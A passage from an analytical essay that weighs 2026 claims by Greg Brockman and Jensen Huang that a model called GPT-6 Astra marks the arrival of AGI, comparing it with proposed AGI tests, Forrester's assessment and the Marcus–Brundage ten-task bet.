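Five months later, Brockman sounded more certain about AGI. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he told reporters on 3 September, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. But he seemed less certain what AGI was, and he was more cautious about whether Astra itself marked its arrival. "I think it might be about this model," he said, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman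 says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, and reports that when a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

If Brockman still had his April standard in mind, the claim was premature. Astra probably completed only about a third of the long tasks in OSWorld 2.0, and it got nearly half the questions wrong on a test about everyday pictures and videos that people find easy. Both results show gaps in basic ability at the kind of task he had described.

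He may have meant something else. Fortune (2026) reports that he had been thinking since 2015 about an AI that uses a computer as a person does, and that he saw computer use as a possible start of the "AGI era". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, the interviewer suggested that AGI has to involve ongoing learning. Brockman agreed that the system should learn from its user and adapt to their needs, but he considered it a detail whether the memories are stored in the weights or in a "scratchpad" of notes. He was surprised by how much progress the models had made using notes.

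Strong AGI also doesn't depend on where the learning is stored. But Brockman mentioned a problem with storing it in notes. During the year, OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written skills to teach its models how the company does things, and a number of these made Astra perform worse. Astra could often find better methods than the ones in its instructions. A firm that replaces its model may therefore have to identify and discard some of what the old one learned.

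In the same interview, Brockman predicted that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". Whether he is right depends on what most people mean by AGI as well as on what the models can do. His prediction could be true even if no system came near strong AGI, as long as most people's thresholds were closer to weak AGI.

News readers could not easily have checked Astra against OpenAI's own definition of AGI, because news outlets gave three versions of it. Business Standard quoted the charter, under which AGI outperforms humans at *most* economically valuable work. Fortune's version required AI to equal or beat humans at *all* such work, and The Next Web's required systems that are "generally smarter than humans". A system with superb reasoning and no memory might meet The Next Web's version. It would have much more trouble meeting the charter's, and it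 would fail Fortune's if even one such job could be done only by people.

Huang made his first claim, in March, in response to a specific test proposed by the podcaster Lex Fridman, in which an AI starts a technology business and grows it until it is worth $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). Huang thought AI could already do this, but he had a modest version in mind. According to R&D World, he imagined an agent making an app that went viral and then "kind of dies away". He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

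Byrnes's example of a billion-dollar company would take years of competent management, but Huang's app needs only one good idea and some luck. If agents released enough apps, one might well succeed, even if no agent could remember its customers or reason as well as an average person.

On 6 September, Huang posted "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI. ASCII.jp's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026) reproduces the post. In it, Huang also stated how many Nvidia chips OpenAI had used to train Astra and said another 400,000 would soon come online, but he didn't define AGI. Astra hadn't built the billion-dollar app that readers who remembered March might have assumed he meant. Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He clearly did, which is a reason to want evidence from someone else but doesn't make his statement false.

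### Comparing Astra with older tests

On 10 September, the AGI Society noted that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that researchers have never agreed on a test for AGI. So it compared Astra with many tests that people had proposed.

These tests have little in common in what they demand. Turing's imitation game tests conversation. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from the machine's design. Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, which is irrelevant to both weak and strong AGI. The Robot Student Test requires a machine to enrol at a university and earn a degree. Its memory requirements are the closest to those of strong AGI, because the machine has to use in its third year what it learned in its first.

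For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tried Astra on several of the other listed abilities. The comparison is still useful because it shows how much of the public evidence came from short, scored tasks. It can't settle whether Astra is an AGI, because researchers would disagree about whether a system that passed the Lovelace Test but failed the coffee test qualifies.

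The AGI Society also warned against adding together what different systems can do. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger, unreleased OpenAI model had found the proof, and Astra had turned it into a form that a computer could check. Metaculus's requirement for a single unified system also excludes combining abilities in this way. So does the definition of strong AGI, unless the systems work together as one product.

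The consultancy Forrester deserves credit for publishing its definition of AGI in August 2025, before it assessed Astra. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* scores Astra on learning, collaborating with people and building its own tools, and concludes that it has reached "competent AGI", the lowest of four stages. Forrester says Astra loses what it learns when a session ends and doesn't adapt to a colleague over months. A system with those gaps could be a weak AGI but not a strong one. However, Forrester's lowest stage only requires a system to be effective "within a specific domain and under close supervision", which doesn't seem general. Forrester also sells advice on preparing for AGI, so it has a commercial interest in saying that AGI has arrived.

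### Marcus's ten tasks

Marcus replied to Huang within hours, objecting that the post offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester quotes him. He pointed to criteria he had agreed on with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes the bet they made in December 2024 about ten tasks. Both accepted that success at eight of them would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

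| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow the plot and jokes of a new film; understand a new novel; write accurate short biographies; learn a new video game within hours |
| Expert | Write legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| The most capable humans | Write a Pulitzer-level book; write an Oscar-level screenplay; make a Nobel-level discovery; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

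The list leaves out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so it matches "on a computer" better than Metaculus's companion question does.

Most people would score four at best, far below the pass mark. Someone who could do everything expected of an ordinary adult and an expert would score six, and would still need two of the four tasks that test the limits of human ability to pass. A commenter under the post and Forrester both complain that the hardest tasks verge on superintelligence. In Lenthall-Cleary's scheme, those tasks belong to weak ASI. A system that scored six could therefore be a strong AGI, so Marcus can't use a failure on this test to show that AI is less general than an ordinary person.

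Success wouldn't prove strong AGI either. A system could complete eight of the ten tasks while failing to follow films and learn games, which most people can do. The bet also allows some tailoring to each task, with up to about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Each task ends with a single finished product, and none requires the system to remember a request from a month earlier.

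Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus also helped write the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard. The dates don't support this, since the bet is about ten months older than that definition and almost two years older than Huang's post. Marcus already had both standards when he answered Huang with the bet, whose hardest tasks set a higher standard than the definition.

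Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a more general objection that doesn't depend on the list. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that claims that AGI has arrived confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility, which they regard as the historical core of the idea of AGI. This argument is stronger against claims of strong AGI than against claims of weak AGI, because puzzle games are a reasonable test of how well a system reasons about new problems but a very poor test of whether it could run a team's expenses.

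The odds of the bet give some idea of Brundage's confidence. He pays $20,000 if AI falls short and Marcus pays $2,000 if it succeeds, so the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks success is at least 91% likely. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave AI a 17% chance. On separate questions, forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI could understand a novel before 2030 and a 90% chance that it could convert proofs. Those questions allow two more years than the bet does, but much of the difference arises because the bet requires AI to do eight things instead of one.
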